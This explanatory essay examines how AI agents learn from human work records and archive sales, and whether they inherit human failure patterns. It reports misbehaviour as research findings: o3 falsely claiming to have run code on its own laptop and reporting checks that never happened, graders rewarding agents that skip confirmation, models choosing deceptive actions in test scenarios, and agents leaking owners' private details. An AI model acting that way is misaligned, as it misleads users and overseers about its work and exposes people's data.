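# What AI agents inherit from human work data, and how well it predicts their failures

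## How agents are built from records of human work

An AI agent is a language model that works on a task over many steps. It uses tools, such as a web browser, a file system or a company's accounting software, and chooses its next step based on the results. Unlike a chatbot, which stops after answering a question, an agent fixing a faulty program may open forty files, run the tests a dozen times and rewrite a function before it reports back.

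Agents get much of their ability from records that people left while working, such as manuals, program code, emails and screen recordings. People therefore often expect an agent trained on these records to work as people do and fail where people fail. How far this is true depends first on how the records are used in training. Some stages of training push a model to reproduce what people did. Another uses human material mainly for the model to practise on, and can lead it to work quite differently.

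An ordinary office task helps illustrate the stages. A supplier writes that an invoice is six weeks overdue, and a manager forwards the message to an accounts clerk, asking them to find out what happened and reply. The clerk looks up the invoice and sees that the accounting system blocked the payment because the amount is higher than on the purchase order. The clerk then searches old messages, which suggest that a colleague in purchasing agreed to a higher price over the phone. The clerk asks the colleague to confirm, corrects the order, releases the payment and writes to the supplier. An agent taking over this job needs access to the same systems and must reach the same result.

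### Three stages of training

Training starts with text prediction. Developers split a large body of text into tokens (words or pieces of words), and at each point the model assigns a probability to every possible next token. The training procedure then adjusts the model to reduce the penalty −log p(next token | all the tokens before it), summed over the text. The penalty is large wherever the model gave a low probability to the token that actually came next. The result is a base model, which can continue almost any kind of document. For the overdue invoice, it can draw on accounting textbooks, forum threads about blocked payments and many apologetic letters to suppliers. But this training doesn't specifically push it to do the job. After the manager's message, it might just as well produce a second complaint from the supplier, since that is also plausible text. The penalty also doesn't distinguish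 good bookkeeping from bad, so the model is trained to predict a careless clerk's email as much as a careful one's.

Fine-tuning on demonstrations applies the same penalty to different text. Developers collect trajectories, which are full sequences of observations and actions from attempts at a task, and train the model to predict the actions. For the invoice, a trajectory would start with the forwarded message, continue through a search in the accounting system, the result of that search, a question to purchasing and so on, and end with the final reply. Developers usually leave tool results out of the penalty, so that the model learns what to do next given those results. The demonstrator strongly influences the order in which the model takes steps, how often it checks and how it phrases the report at the end. A well-known weakness of demonstrations is that they cover only the situations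 the demonstrator got into. A demonstrator who never opened the wrong invoice leaves no example of noticing the mistake and backing out.

In reinforcement learning, the model makes its own attempts at a task. Developers set up a practice environment, such as a copy of the accounting software with a few hundred invoices in it, and a grader that scores each attempt. In one simple version, the model attempts the same task sixteen times, and the training algorithm compares each score with the average, then makes the actions in the better attempts more probable and those in the worse ones less probable. The training objective is the average of R(τ), where τ is a trajectory the model produced and R is the grader's score, so it does not include the clerk's own steps. If the grader checks only that the ledger shows the right payment and that the supplier received a reply, an agent that asked purchasing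 to confirm the price gets the same score as one that overwrote the purchase order without asking. Reward can therefore move an agent away from the way people do the job. SmarterArticles' *Your Commits Are for Sale* (2026), a blog essay on the trade in code histories, cites reporting by TIME that the gains from this kind of training have been largest in coding, where results are easy to verify.

Developers can therefore use the same archive in very different ways. A model trained to predict a company's chat history learns how the staff wrote and what they tended to do next. If developers instead load that history into a practice environment, the agent can search it, and can score well while working nothing like the people who wrote the messages. Developers can also hold the history back and use it only as a test. It is hard to predict what a company's agents will copy from the human records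 it bought without knowing which of these uses the company intended.

### What the records hold and what they leave out

Finished products, such as reports, published code, completed spreadsheets and letters to suppliers, are the easiest records to obtain. They contain the result but almost nothing about how someone reached it. For example, someone reading a letter to a supplier couldn't tell that the clerk started with the wrong invoice number, or that resolving a question about the price took two days while writing the letter took five minutes.

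Software is unusual because its ordinary tools save the steps of the work as well as the result. A version-control system stores each change to a program as a "commit", with its author and time, and a "pull request" keeps a proposed change together with reviewers' comments. SmarterArticles contrasts a public code library, which shows what working software looks like, with a private repository, which holds the full history of false starts, reversed changes and reviewers' objections. Turing, a company that supplies AI developers with training data, made the same case in December 2025 when it announced Project Lazarus, a programme to buy repositories, design documents, testing logs and internal wikis from defunct startups. It said existing datasets "fail to capture the texture of real work". Turing has a commercial interest in this argument, but the difference it describes is real. However,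 a commit history holds only what the programmer chose to save, so an afternoon of failed attempts between two commits may leave no trace. Most step histories outside software record even less. An accounting system's log might show that a purchase order was changed at ten past two, but not why.

Recordings of clicks, keystrokes and screens are far more detailed than any other record, and they preserve the hesitations and wrong turns that people leave out elsewhere. But they don't capture people's reasons. A recording of the clerk would show an old message on the screen and, a minute later, a new number in a field. A model would have to infer that the clerk based the number on the message, and anything the clerk settled by phone would be missing.

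Buyers probably value workplace messages highly because people give each other reasons in them. Nick Heiner, who leads the building of practice environments at the data company Surge AI, told MIT Technology Review that one company's Slack history could be worth more than another's Slack, email and calendars combined if its conversations have variety and depth (Newsroom America, *MIT Technology Review Reports Rise of Startup Data Sales to AI Labs*, 2026). Messages are still incomplete because colleagues leave out what they both already know, and people don't describe their work neutrally when reporting to a manager.

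Much of the value of these records comes from combining different kinds. 财联社's *报价30万美元！AI开始“吃”倒闭公司的聊天记录了* (2026), a Chinese news report on the archive trade, follows a single IT fault through a company's systems. A ticket records that an employee cannot log in to a website, engineers discuss the cause on Slack, an email contains the final solution, and the code history contains the accompanying change. Each record is nearly useless for teaching a model to fix faults until it is combined with the others into something close to a worked example. A developer would still have to turn that example into a sequence of actions before a model could imitate it.

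The last kind of record is a task with a grader. It pairs a request with some means of judging the result, such as a test program, a checklist or a professional's finished work for comparison. It includes a standard for what counts as done, which the other records mostly lack. It doesn't include the steps from request to result, but reinforcement learning doesn't need them.

### Where the records went in 2026

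Meta made the most direct attempt to collect clicks and screens. In April 2026 it began the Model Capability Initiative, installing software on its US employees' computers that recorded mouse movements, clicks, keystrokes and occasional screenshots. Platformer's *The week that Meta employees became training data* quotes a spokesman as saying that models meant to help people with everyday tasks on computers need "real examples of how people actually use them", including how they use dropdown menus. Staff could not opt out on a work laptop. Alexandr Wang, whom Meta put in charge of its superintelligence team in 2025, had described the shortage of such data a year earlier, while running the data company Scale AI. He said there was no pool of valuable agent data "just sitting around anywhere", so companies had to work out how to produce it.

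*Meta backs off tracking workers' keystrokes after they revolt* (Toohey, 2026) reported that after weeks of protest and a petition with more than 1,500 signatures, Meta let employees pause the recording for up to 30 minutes at a time or request an exemption. On 22 June the company halted the programme after finding that anyone on staff could read sensitive employee data, reportedly including private conversations, performance data and transcriptions. In mid-September, Business Standard's *Meta tried to turn employee activity into AI data. The plan backfired* (2026) described the programme as suspended.

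It is unclear whether any model learned from the recordings. The Next Web reported in *Meta pauses its employee mouse-tracking program over data-security fears* (2026) that the tool fed its recordings into Meta's models as training data. In its own statements, Meta said only that training was the programme's purpose, and it named no model trained on the recordings. Meta paused the programme only about two months after launch, so it would be rash to explain any Meta agent's behaviour by this data.

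There is now something like a regular market for the archives of whole companies. Much of the supply comes from firms that wind up failed startups. One of these firms, SimpleClosure, sold almost 100 datasets for more than a million dollars in all, according to heise online's *Lucrative internal data*, which summarises an April 2026 report in Forbes. The article gives a typical price of $10,000 to $100,000, so most sales were presumably near the lower end. Newsroom America reports that SimpleClosure's data platform had handled more than 150 deals by October, and that 47% of the company's deals included code or data. One founder got roughly $25,000 for the code of a crypto startup and expected perhaps $15,000 more for its Google, Notion, Figma and Slack data.

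Some buyers approach companies and developers directly. Eight days after the startup Warmly announced its sale to the software company HubSpot, the data supplier Mercor offered up to $300,000 for Warmly's Slack messages, code history, project records, files and meeting transcripts, 财联社 reported. Warmly's founder declined. Google wrote to some Android developers in June, offering to pay for their apps' code and for archived projects, according to SmarterArticles. 财联社 also reported that the data company Protege has handled at least $100 million of deals so far in 2026, compared with about $30 million in the same period a year earlier.

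Google also made the largest known purchase. Spirit Airlines, a US carrier, stopped flying in May 2026, and in August Google won the bankruptcy auction for the airline's internal data at $10 million, ahead of Mercor's $7.5 million bid. *Google pays $10M for Spirit Airlines emails, chats, documents* (Bomey, 2026) quotes the company as saying the data "can be helpful in improving our products and AI models".

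The court filings list the contents in unusual detail, and PPC Land's *Google wins bankrupt Spirit Airlines data for 10 million* (2026) goes through them line by line. Nearly every kind of record is there:

- 100 million emails from 80,000 accounts, going back to 2018, and 500 million records from the chat system Microsoft Teams
- about 37.7 million files in shared and personal storage, and 667,563 IT tickets
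- 516 code repositories, with 372,585 commits and 43,170 pull requests including the review threads
- 851,590 invoices since January 2019, along with board presentations and successive marked-up versions of contracts

(SmarterArticles cites a November filing with a far higher count of 1.9 billion emails. News reports on the court's final ruling kept the figure of 100 million.)

For training, these counts matter less than a clause in the sale agreement that requires a third party to remove personal information before Google receives the files, while preserving "referential integrity". This means that an identifier appearing in several systems still matches after the cleaning, so an invoice number in the ledger would still lead to the same invoice in the purchasing system. A buyer might then be able to rebuild a case like the clerk's overdue invoice from start to finish, except for the phone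 call.

The gaps in the archive are also systematic. The August filings excluded some 31 million recordings of customer calls and nearly 16 million customer chat sessions, so most records of the airline's dealings with passengers are missing. Smalley (2026), in *Judge signs off on sale of Spirit Airlines’ data to Google*, reports that Google later agreed to leave out health data, drug and alcohol tests, identity documents, and safety and disciplinary records after the flight attendants' union objected. There are good privacy reasons for this, but it also removes some of the company's plainest records of what went wrong and who did it. The judge approved the sale on 17 November 2026, and since the data must be cleaned before delivery, it is unlikely that any agent in use in early December had learned from Spirit's records.

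How buyers use such archives is only partly known. Surge AI puts the material into what it calls reinforcement-learning gyms, the practice environments of the third training stage. SmarterArticles reports that Heiner wants archives with varied situations, disagreements and judgement calls. Google has spoken of model training in general terms, which could mean any of the stages. Archives come on the market mainly when a company fails or is bought, so a model that learned to predict them would learn disproportionately from firms in trouble. That may not do much harm, since a bankrupt airline can have excellent bookkeepers, but these archives are an unusual sample of human work.

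OpenAI has sought examples of tasks paired with human work that can serve as a standard. eWeek's *Inside OpenAI's New Experiment* (2026), which summarises January reporting by WIRED, describes a project with the data company Handshake AI in which contractors upload work from their present or former jobs. Each submission pairs the original request from a manager or colleague with the actual file the contractor produced in response. Contractors may also submit realistic invented examples, and they must remove confidential and personal details themselves.

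The project's purpose, according to an internal document that WIRED saw, is to "measure how well AI models perform on those tasks" against a human baseline. If the contractors' files are used only for this evaluation, they would not affect how a model works. The format would suit reinforcement learning equally well, with the request as the task and the professional's file as a guide for the grader, but the reported documents contain no sign of such a plan. Even then, a model would learn what the contractor considers a good result, but not the steps the contractor took to produce it. OpenAI had also looked into acquiring data from businesses that had shut down, but dropped the idea because it doubted that all the personal information could be removed.

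### Trajectories that models write

For fine-tuning on demonstrations, the stage where steps matter most, the best-documented recipes rely mainly on demonstrations by existing models rather than people. Raoof, Zhuang and colleagues (2026) published one in full in *Data Recipes for Agentic Models*. They give a task to an existing model, the "teacher", in an isolated computer, record everything it does, and train a smaller model to reproduce the recording. Their final training set of 100,000 such examples, none demonstrated by a human, brought a model with 32 billion parameters to an average of 44.8% on seven tests of agent ability, compared with 40.9% for the best earlier model with open training data.

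People still supply some of the raw material for training agents, and its source affects the results. Raoof and colleagues compared 95 ways of obtaining tasks, generating 10,000 trajectories for each and training the same small model on them. Questions that people had posted on SuperUser, a help forum for computer users, gave the best result on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a test of command-line work, with a score of 10.9% compared with 0.4% for the worst source. For repairing faults in real software, a synthetic set of bug-fixing tasks gave the best result, 32.3%, compared with 13.3% for the SuperUser questions. Having a language model rewrite the tasks to make them harder or clearer did not reliably improve results. Human questions were therefore among the best starting points for some abilities, but a teacher model did the work recorded in the trajectories. That model had itself learned from human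 text, so any human habits the student picks up from the trajectories are second-hand.

It is hard to say how far this holds for the leading commercial agents, because their developers disclose so little. Raoof and colleagues give the example of DeepSeek's V4, an openly released Chinese model whose accompanying paper runs to more than 50 pages but has only two paragraphs on the training data. Any figure for the share of model-written data across the industry would be guesswork. In reinforcement learning, however, the agent by definition produces its own trajectories, so the more of its training takes that form, the smaller the part in which it learns by copying a person's steps.

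The companies paying for real workplace records have not shown that these records make better agents than the substitutes do. According to Newsroom America's summary, MIT Technology Review noted in October 2026 that no company had released a test comparing training on real-world data with the alternatives. The prices are evidence only of what buyers believe. SmarterArticles, citing TIME, reports that Heiner defended the Spirit purchase as sensible for a company that expects its agent to apply what it learns to other industries.

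A proper test would be straightforward. Researchers would train two copies of the same base model on the same tasks, one with human trajectories and the other with model-written ones, then compare how often each succeeds and how each goes about the work. The experiments by Raoof and colleagues have a similar design, because they vary one ingredient at a time and hold the rest fixed. But they varied the source of the tasks, the selection of examples and the choice of teacher, and every teacher was a model.

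## What counts as inheriting a working pattern

A working pattern is a regular way of doing a task. An agent inherits one from the people in its training records if it would lack the pattern, or show it less, had those records been different and the task and reward the same. Training two copies of a model on different records would show whether this had happened, as well as which records are worth buying.

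An agent can work the way a person does without having inherited the pattern from human work data. For example, an agent and an accounts clerk may both look up an invoice before paying it. The agent may have picked this up from records of clerks, or it may have learned in a practice environment that payments without an invoice number fail.

### Changing the records and keeping the rest fixed

Biologists have the same difficulty with animals that seem to copy each other. One of their methods is the two-action test, which uses a food box that can be opened in two ways for the same reward. The observing animal sees only one of them. In an experiment by Heyes and Saggerson, young budgerigars watched another bird either pull a stopper out of a food box or push it in, and then preferred the method they had seen. Suwandschieff, Wein and colleagues repeated the test with kea, a large New Zealand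 parrot, in *Two-action task, testing imitative social learning in kea (Nestor notabilis)* (2023). Nine kea that had watched trained birds push the stopper then pulled it 555 times and pushed it 6 times. Nine kea that had seen no demonstration did almost the same, with 593 pulls and 10 pushes.

If the demonstrators had pulled, observers and demonstrators would have matched almost perfectly, but the match would not have been evidence of copying. The demonstrations did help the observers remove the stopper faster in the first session, but by the second session the other birds had caught up through their own experience. Human demonstrations could similarly speed up the start of reinforcement learning for some agents without affecting the method they end up using.

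For agents, the definition needs a little notation. Let P(b | D, R, S, C) be the probability that an agent shows pattern b. D is the human records behind its training, R the training tasks and their reward, S the software around the model, and C the context, meaning everything the model can read during the job. The degree of inheritance is then

P(b | D₁, R, S, C) − P(b | D₂, R, S, C),

where people show the pattern in D₁ and don't in D₂. The second set of records can't be empty, because a model without any human text couldn't read the request. A useful comparison would be between clerks who confirm a changed price and clerks who don't. Training also involves chance, so researchers need several runs of each kind before they can trust a small difference.

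Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) came close to this design in *Alignment Pretraining*. They trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch and varied only the text about AI systems. One model got ordinary web text, and another got the same text with most discussion of AI removed. Two more got the ordinary text plus synthetic documents, about 1% of the total, which showed AI systems behaving badly in high-stakes situations for one model and behaving well for the other. The researchers then gave each model scenarios with two possible actions, one of them harmful or deceptive. The model trained on ordinary text chose the bad action 45% of the time, and the one trained on filtered text chose it 31% of the time. Adding documents about bad behaviour to the ordinary text raised the rate to 51%, and adding documents about good behaviour cut it to 9%.

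This is strong evidence that training text can shape what a model does. But the text described AI systems rather than recording people at work, and choosing between two written options is very different from completing a task with fifty steps. Each run also took about 20,000 hours on high-end AI chips (H100s), so few groups could afford many of these comparisons.

A design that takes less compute leaves pretraining unchanged and swaps the fine-tuning data. In *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025) fine-tuned two base models, OLMo-7B and T5-11B, each on its own instruction data and on the other's, with three random seeds. They measured 32 cognitive biases, such as whether an irrelevant figure in a question pulls the answer towards it. Models with the same base had more similar biases than models with the same fine-tuning data, and changing the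 random seed added only a little variation. The experiment traces the biases to the base model, but the two base models differ in size and design as well as in training text, so it can't show how much of the bias came from human writing.

### Likeness from other sources

Convergence means that agents and humans work the same way because the task or the reward favours it. If test programs grade an agent's work, the agent will probably learn to run tests after changing code, whatever the programmers in its training data did. In the notation above, changing D leaves the pattern in place, while changing R can remove it.

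Some patterns have both causes. An agent might first learn to run tests from programmers and then keep the habit because running tests earns reward. Under the definition, this counts as convergence if an agent trained on records of careless programmers would have developed the same habit. This classification is useful for prediction because it means that changing the records wouldn't change the habit.

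An agent can also copy its current user or the documents it is given. A clerk who always writes in lower case may soon get lower-case drafts back, even though the model hasn't changed. Researchers can check for this by giving the same model the same job in a fresh session, with a different user's messages and files.

The software around the model, often called a harness, also shapes an agent's habits. It passes tool results to the model, adds standing instructions and helps determine when a job ends. The LessWrong post *your agents are not time aware* reports experiments in which OpenAI's GPT-5.6 took about 2.5 times as many turns in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding harness, as in OpenAI's own Codex. Someone who had seen the model only in Claude Code might have called it thorough and looked for the reason in its training data.

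### Levels of likeness

An agent may resemble a person in some respects and not in others. For the overdue invoice from the supplier, the main levels look like this:

| Level | Like the clerk | Unlike the clerk |
|---|---|---|
| Goals | Gets the supplier paid the right amount | Gets the complaint marked as resolved |
| Order of steps | Looks up the invoice, then searches old messages | Reads the whole message archive first |
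| Tools | Works through the accounting program's screens | Writes a script that queries the database |
| Checking | Asks purchasing to confirm the price | Accepts the price in an old message |
| Reporting | Writes a short apology to the supplier | Sends a list of changed database fields |
| Errors | Opens an invoice with a similar number | Invents an invoice number |

Different parts of training can affect different rows. Emails contain plenty of evidence about reporting but very little about checking. A grader that compares the agent's result with a professional's finished file rewards the agent for reaching the same goal, whatever steps it takes. The kea likewise shared their demonstrators' goal but used another method. A humanlike letter therefore does not show that the agent checked the price as a clerk would have.

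Animal research has useful terms for different kinds of copying. *Social Learning in Horses*, a review, separates goal emulation, which reproduces the result of another animal's behaviour, from imitation, which reproduces the movements. It calls copying a whole sequence "program-level imitation". Observers easily confuse emulation with imitation. *Evidence for Emulation in Chimpanzees in Social Settings* discusses an experiment in which chimpanzees saw another animal either lift a block with a stick or push the stick through a hole. A chimpanzee that copied only the result of the second action, a stick in the hole, would seem to have copied the movement too.

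Logs of office work have the same weakness. If an agent corrects a purchase order, releases the payment and writes to the supplier, its log will resemble that of a clerk who took the same steps, even if the two reached each decision differently. The sequence may also be forced, since the accounting system blocks the payment until someone has corrected the purchase order. A matching sequence is evidence of an inherited pattern mainly when another sequence would have worked equally well.

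### Time estimates

Coding agents often give estimates that would suit a human programmer and then finish far sooner. The blog post *coding agents sense of time* collects several reports of this. Eivind Kjosbakken described a chatbot feature that took a day after Claude had estimated three to four weeks. Clinton Stark reported a phase of work that took about ten minutes after an estimate of six to eight hours. Such anecdotes tend to be extreme cases, but experiments have also found that models overestimate. In *Can LLMs Perceive Time?*, Garikaparthi (2026) asked models how long they would need for 68 short tasks and then timed them. The median estimate was 6.1 times the actual duration for GPT-5 and 3.6 times for GPT-4o. In six tasks with several steps and tools, estimates were off by a factor of five to ten.

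Inheritance is an obvious explanation for the overestimate, since nearly every duration in older project plans and blog posts describes human work. But Garikaparthi found no overestimate in two small open models that had also learned from human text. Their median estimates were 0.55 and 0.78 times the actual duration. Another possible cause is that a model has no access to its own speed, which even perfect records of human work wouldn't supply. The same 200 tokens of code might take four seconds on one machine and twenty on another.

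*Your agents are not time aware* tested whether models give human durations when they estimate their own. It asked them in 4,100 fresh sessions how long a task would take "you", or a frontier AI agent, or a skilled human professional. Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol gave estimates for humans that were three to four times longer than those for themselves, so they weren't simply quoting human durations. On short tasks, though, their estimates for themselves were no shorter than those for people. Both models still overestimated their own times on tasks they completed successfully, Fable by a factor of 3.1 and Sol by 9.9. Plausibly, they start from a human figure and don't reduce it enough.

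The harness seems to matter little here, because both models gave roughly the same forecasts in Claude Code and in Codex. Context matters more, since an agent in a shared environment that had seen another agent's time estimate gave one within 2 minutes of it, compared with a gap of 19 minutes in matched controls. None of these experiments changed the training data, so inheritance is likely but unproven. A direct test would be to add many accurately timed agent runs to the training data and check whether the estimates shrink.

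These agents overestimate how long their own work will take, whereas people tend to underestimate it, an error called the planning fallacy. So even if the agents' estimates are inherited, the error isn't a human one. The agents may have taken correct facts about people from the records and applied them to themselves, although they work much faster, which produced a mistake that few programmers would make about their own work.

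### The physical laptop

OpenAI's model o3 sometimes said that it had run code on its own MacBook Pro, and described making mistakes when copying a number from the screen by hand. A Claude model that ran a small vending business told a customer it would deliver products in person, wearing a navy blue blazer and a red tie. In *The Persona Selection Model*, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) describe both cases and attribute them to the human characters that a model learns to simulate from text.

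Details such as the blazer and the MacBook are almost certainly inherited. No task requires a blazer, and a model trained on text in which nobody owned a laptop would be unlikely to mention one. The habit of reporting a check that never happened has a less certain origin. Models might learn it from people who do the same, or from graders who rewarded answers that sounded verified. Changing the records could therefore remove the MacBook without stopping the false reports. In either case, o3 resembles people only in how it reports its work, since it had no laptop and couldn't have worked in the way it described.

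### Agents that resemble their owners

On Moltbook, a social platform for AI agents that opened in January 2026, many agents resemble their owners in ways that probably have little to do with training. The agents run on OpenClaw, open-source software that lets people connect a commercial language model to their own files and tools. In *Behavioral Transfer in AI Agents*, Luo, Zhang and colleagues (2026) matched 10,659 agents with their owners' Twitter accounts and compared them on 43 features, including topics, political leaning, mood and punctuation.

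Agents did resemble their particular owners. After correction for the number of tests, 37 of the 43 features correlated significantly between agent and owner, and the correlations disappeared when the researchers paired agents and owners at random. But most of the correlations were weak, with a median of 0.067 across all features and a high of 0.174, for the share of capital letters. Luo and colleagues cite earlier work in which the same person's style on two platforms correlated at about 0.10 to 0.15. With at most ten tweets per owner, noise probably hides some of the resemblance.

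Training is unlikely to be why an agent writes like its owner, because all users of a commercial model get the same weights, the numbers that training sets. The model can't have learned in training to write like a particular owner whenever that owner runs it, unless something in the session identifies them, such as their instructions, files or past conversations. Owners may also choose different models, which could slightly increase the likeness.

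Luo and colleagues tried to work out how agents come to resemble their owners. About half the agents had no public biography, and among these 33 of the 37 features remained significant, so the biography can't explain most of the effect. Owner-agent pairs that matched in one respect, such as mood, also tended to match in others, such as style. The researchers therefore favour accumulated interaction between owner and agent as the explanation, but they call this a conclusion "of consistency, not proof", since they could see neither the private configuration files nor the conversations. An owner could have described topics, tone and values together in a configuration file, which could also make a pair match in several respects.

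Some of the supposed agents may have been people posting by hand, but at least 32 of the 37 correlations remained when the researchers removed the accounts that looked most human, up to a fifth of the sample. The direction of influence is less certain than the researchers suggest, because some owners may have been tweeting about what their agents wrote. The researchers write that the owners' tweets all predate the agents, but they collected each owner's latest tweets on 7 February, ten days after the platform opened, and did not exclude recent ones.

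This design can't detect traits that all agents share, where inheritance from training would mostly appear. The agents were on average much more cheerful than their owners, with mean sentiment scores of 0.447 and 0.129 respectively on a scale from −1 to 1. We can't infer anything about a particular owner from that difference. It might come from training or from the platform's norms, and correlations between owners and agents can't distinguish between the two.

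An agent's likeness to its owner can still help predict a failure when it comes from context rather than training data, because an agent that has absorbed more about its owner has more to reveal. Luo and colleagues found that 34.6% of the agents had posted sensitive information about their owners, such as their job, location or finances, that was not in the agent's public biography. Agents that resembled their owners more were slightly more likely to do so, by 1.3 percentage points for each standard deviation of likeness.

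### The argument that agents will fail as people do

With these distinctions, the case for expecting human failures from agents can be set out in steps:

1. Agents learn from human work records.
2. Training on these records copies people's working patterns.
3. The patterns survive reinforcement learning.
4. They survive scale.
5. Therefore, agents will fail as people do.

The first four conditions have to hold for the same patterns. It wouldn't help if training copied people's careless checking and their polite emails, but only the politeness survived.

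Premise 1 is true of base models, which learn from vast amounts of human text. It is less clear for the later stages of training. *Beneficial Reasoning Behaviors in Agentic Search and Effective Post-training to Obtain Them* (2025) describes search agents that learned from trajectories written by Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash. The researchers generated ten trajectories for each question and kept only those that showed all four reasoning habits they wanted. Any human habits in these trajectories came through Gemini, and the filter also determined which ones the agents saw. If changing the human text that a teacher model learned from made no difference to how its student models work, that would be evidence against the premise.

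Premise 2 would be false if researchers changed how people worked in the records, kept the subject matter the same, and found that the agent worked as before. It would also count against the premise if the agent's behaviour moved away from the pattern in the records. Tice and colleagues found an effect of this kind. After all their models had received the same further training, the model given extra documents about badly behaved AI systems chose the bad action less often than the model given ordinary text. The extra documents had changed the model's behaviour without making it copy the examples. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure may have made the bad behaviour easier for later training to remove.

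The decisive experiment for premise 3 would give identical reinforcement learning to two models with different habits. If both ended up working the same way, the habits would not have survived. *Alignment Pretraining* doesn't settle this, because its further training used example answers and pairs of better and worse answers, with no stage in which the model attempted long tasks for reward. The model that had read about well-behaved AI systems did keep a large advantage after that training, choosing the bad action 9% of the time compared with 34% for the ordinary model.

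*Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners* (2025) is more relevant. Llama and Qwen models improved substantially through reinforcement learning after researchers gave them examples of backtracking, which means abandoning an approach that isn't working. The presence of such habits mattered more than whether the example solutions were correct. Starting habits therefore affect what this training achieves. But backtracking helps a model reach right answers, so reward would probably preserve it. A habit that doesn't affect the score, such as apologising in every email, would better test whether habits survive training, and one that lowers the score would be an even harder test.

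### Four meanings of scale

Premise 4 is really several claims, because people use "scale" for at least four things.

- **Model size** is the number of parameters, the adjustable numbers in the model. The premise fails here if a pattern fades in larger models trained on the same records with the same reward.
- **Amount of training** can mean more text or more reinforcement learning, and these may push in opposite directions. More text prediction gives a model more chances to reproduce human habits, while more practice gives reward more chances to replace them. The premise fails if the pattern shrinks steadily as training continues.
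- **Task length** is usually measured by how long a person would need. According to *your agents are not time aware*, the research group METR finds that frontier models succeed half the time at tasks of 17 hours, a figure known as a 50% time horizon. The premise fails if a pattern seen in short tasks disappears in long ones, for example because the agent has time to notice and correct it.
- **Number of copies** is how many agents run at once from the same model. The premise fails if a pattern in the single agent disappears when copies share the work, perhaps because they check each other.

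A pattern can matter more in longer tasks even if it's no more common at each step. If an agent skips a necessary check with probability p at each step, and the steps are independent, the chance of at least one skipped check in n steps is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. With p at 1%, this is about 10% for ten steps and 63% for a hundred. The formula is only a rough guide because real steps aren't independent, and an agent that skips one check may well skip the next. Copies of one model also start with the same habits, so they may all skip the same check, whereas a group of clerks would have somewhat different habits.

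### From shared patterns to shared failures

Even if premises 1 to 4 are true, the conclusion needs a further premise, that agents' failures come mainly from the patterns they inherited. The time estimates show why this premise might be false. The lack of a clock can cause an error that human carelessness wouldn't explain. Human durations in the records can make that error worse, but the agent still didn't inherit it from the way people work. Other failures may come from reward, the harness or instructions in the context.

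The strength of the conclusion also matters. It is hard to doubt that some agent failures will resemble human ones, but a company deciding what to delegate would get more use from the stronger claim that someone who knows how people fail at a job can predict how an agent will fail at it.

To test the stronger claim, researchers would give people and agents the same tasks with the same information, and record which tasks each group fails and how. Supporting the claim would require cases where several mistakes were equally open to both, and the agents made the one that people usually make. Agreement on which tasks are hard wouldn't be enough, because an ambiguous task can cause both to fail. For example, if a supplier's message leaves out the invoice number and two invoices match, a clerk and an agent may both pay the wrong one, which is convergence in failure. The claim would be wrong if knowing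 the human mistakes didn't improve predictions of the agents' mistakes beyond what task difficulty already allowed.

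## How training on human records copies human habits

Text prediction and fine-tuning on demonstrations train a model to match the records, whether the work in them is good or bad, so models will probably pick up people's working patterns, including their mistakes, at least at first. Once an agent starts acting, though, some errors in the records disappear and others become more common. Agents also make errors that the people in the records never made.

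Suppose that clerks who find a blocked payment ask purchasing to confirm the new price 40% of the time, and otherwise overwrite the purchase order without asking. Let q be the probability that the model gives to asking. If nothing in the earlier text reveals which kind of clerk is at work, the average penalty is

−0.4 log q − 0.6 log(1 − q).

With natural logarithms, the penalty is lowest at q = 0.4, where it is 0.67. A model with q = 0.9 would do the bookkeeping better than the clerks, but its penalty would be 1.42, so training would push it back towards 0.4. The same is true for any number of possible actions. If people take action i with frequency pᵢ and the model gives it probability qᵢ, the penalty exceeds its minimum by Σ pᵢ log(pᵢ/qᵢ), which is zero only when the model's probabilities match people's frequencies. A model that had learned its records perfectly would therefore make the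 same mistakes as people, equally often.

The earlier text usually contains clues about who wrote it. After three messages from a clerk who double-checks everything, the model may assign an 80% probability to the clerk asking a question next. After three hasty messages, it may assign only 10%. The model reproduces the mix of behaviour among people who might have written the text so far.

### Shared and scattered errors

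Developers can adjust how often an agent takes each action by setting a "temperature", τ. The software raises each action's learned probability to the power 1/τ, then rescales the results to add up to 1. At τ = 1 the agent acts in the proportions it learned, and when τ is near zero it almost always takes the most likely action.

Whether a low temperature helps depends on how workers' errors are distributed. In both columns below, 40% of workers choose the right action. The other 60% are split evenly among six wrong actions in one column and all make the same mistake in the other.

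| Temperature | Agent is right if errors scatter | Agent is right if workers share one error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 40% |
| 0.5 | 73% | 31% |
| 0.25 | 98% | 16% |
| near 0 | 100% | 0% |

An agent that always takes the most likely action can get a step right even when most workers got it wrong, as long as they made different mistakes and the correct action was still the most common one. But if 60% of workers make the same mistake, the agent makes it every time.

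Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Transcendence*, found a benefit of this effect in chess. They trained small models to predict the text of human games from the website Lichess, without giving them the rules or a view of the board. Each model learned only from players rated up to a set maximum. At a temperature of 0.001, the models trained on players rated up to 1000 and up to 1300 both played at a rating of around 1500. The model trained on players rated up to 1500 did not surpass those players.

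Lowering the weakest model's temperature raised its estimated chance of winning by only about 2 percentage points on average, and much of that gain came from a few positions. This fits the idea that weak players play reasonably until they blunder, and blunder in different ways. Zhang and colleagues also proved that a model trained on an even mix of players and run at a temperature of 1 can't beat the best of them, because its expected result is the average of theirs.

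The researchers think the 1500 model failed to improve because its training data was less varied. The stronger players' moves did vary less, although the researchers could measure this only in common positions, mostly openings and endgames. A player rated 1000 may resemble a better player who sometimes makes mistakes. The errors that remain at 1500 may be ones that many players share, which a majority vote can't remove.

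Slips such as mistyping a price probably vary from clerk to clerk. Clerks are more likely to share habits, such as accepting the price in an old message or skipping a tedious check before a deadline. An agent trained on the office's records should then make fewer slips than the clerks but more of the errors they share. This is a guess from arithmetic and chess, not a measured result. It also assumes that the records show many people in the same situation. If they cover only three clerks, one clerk's odd habit could easily be the most likely action.

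### Errors that lead to more errors

In a long job, a mistake also changes what the agent sees next. If it opens the wrong invoice, it may see a supplier and an amount that match nothing in the demonstrations, which makes another mistake more likely. Ross and Bagnell (2010) showed in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning* that the resulting loss can grow with the square of the number of steps.

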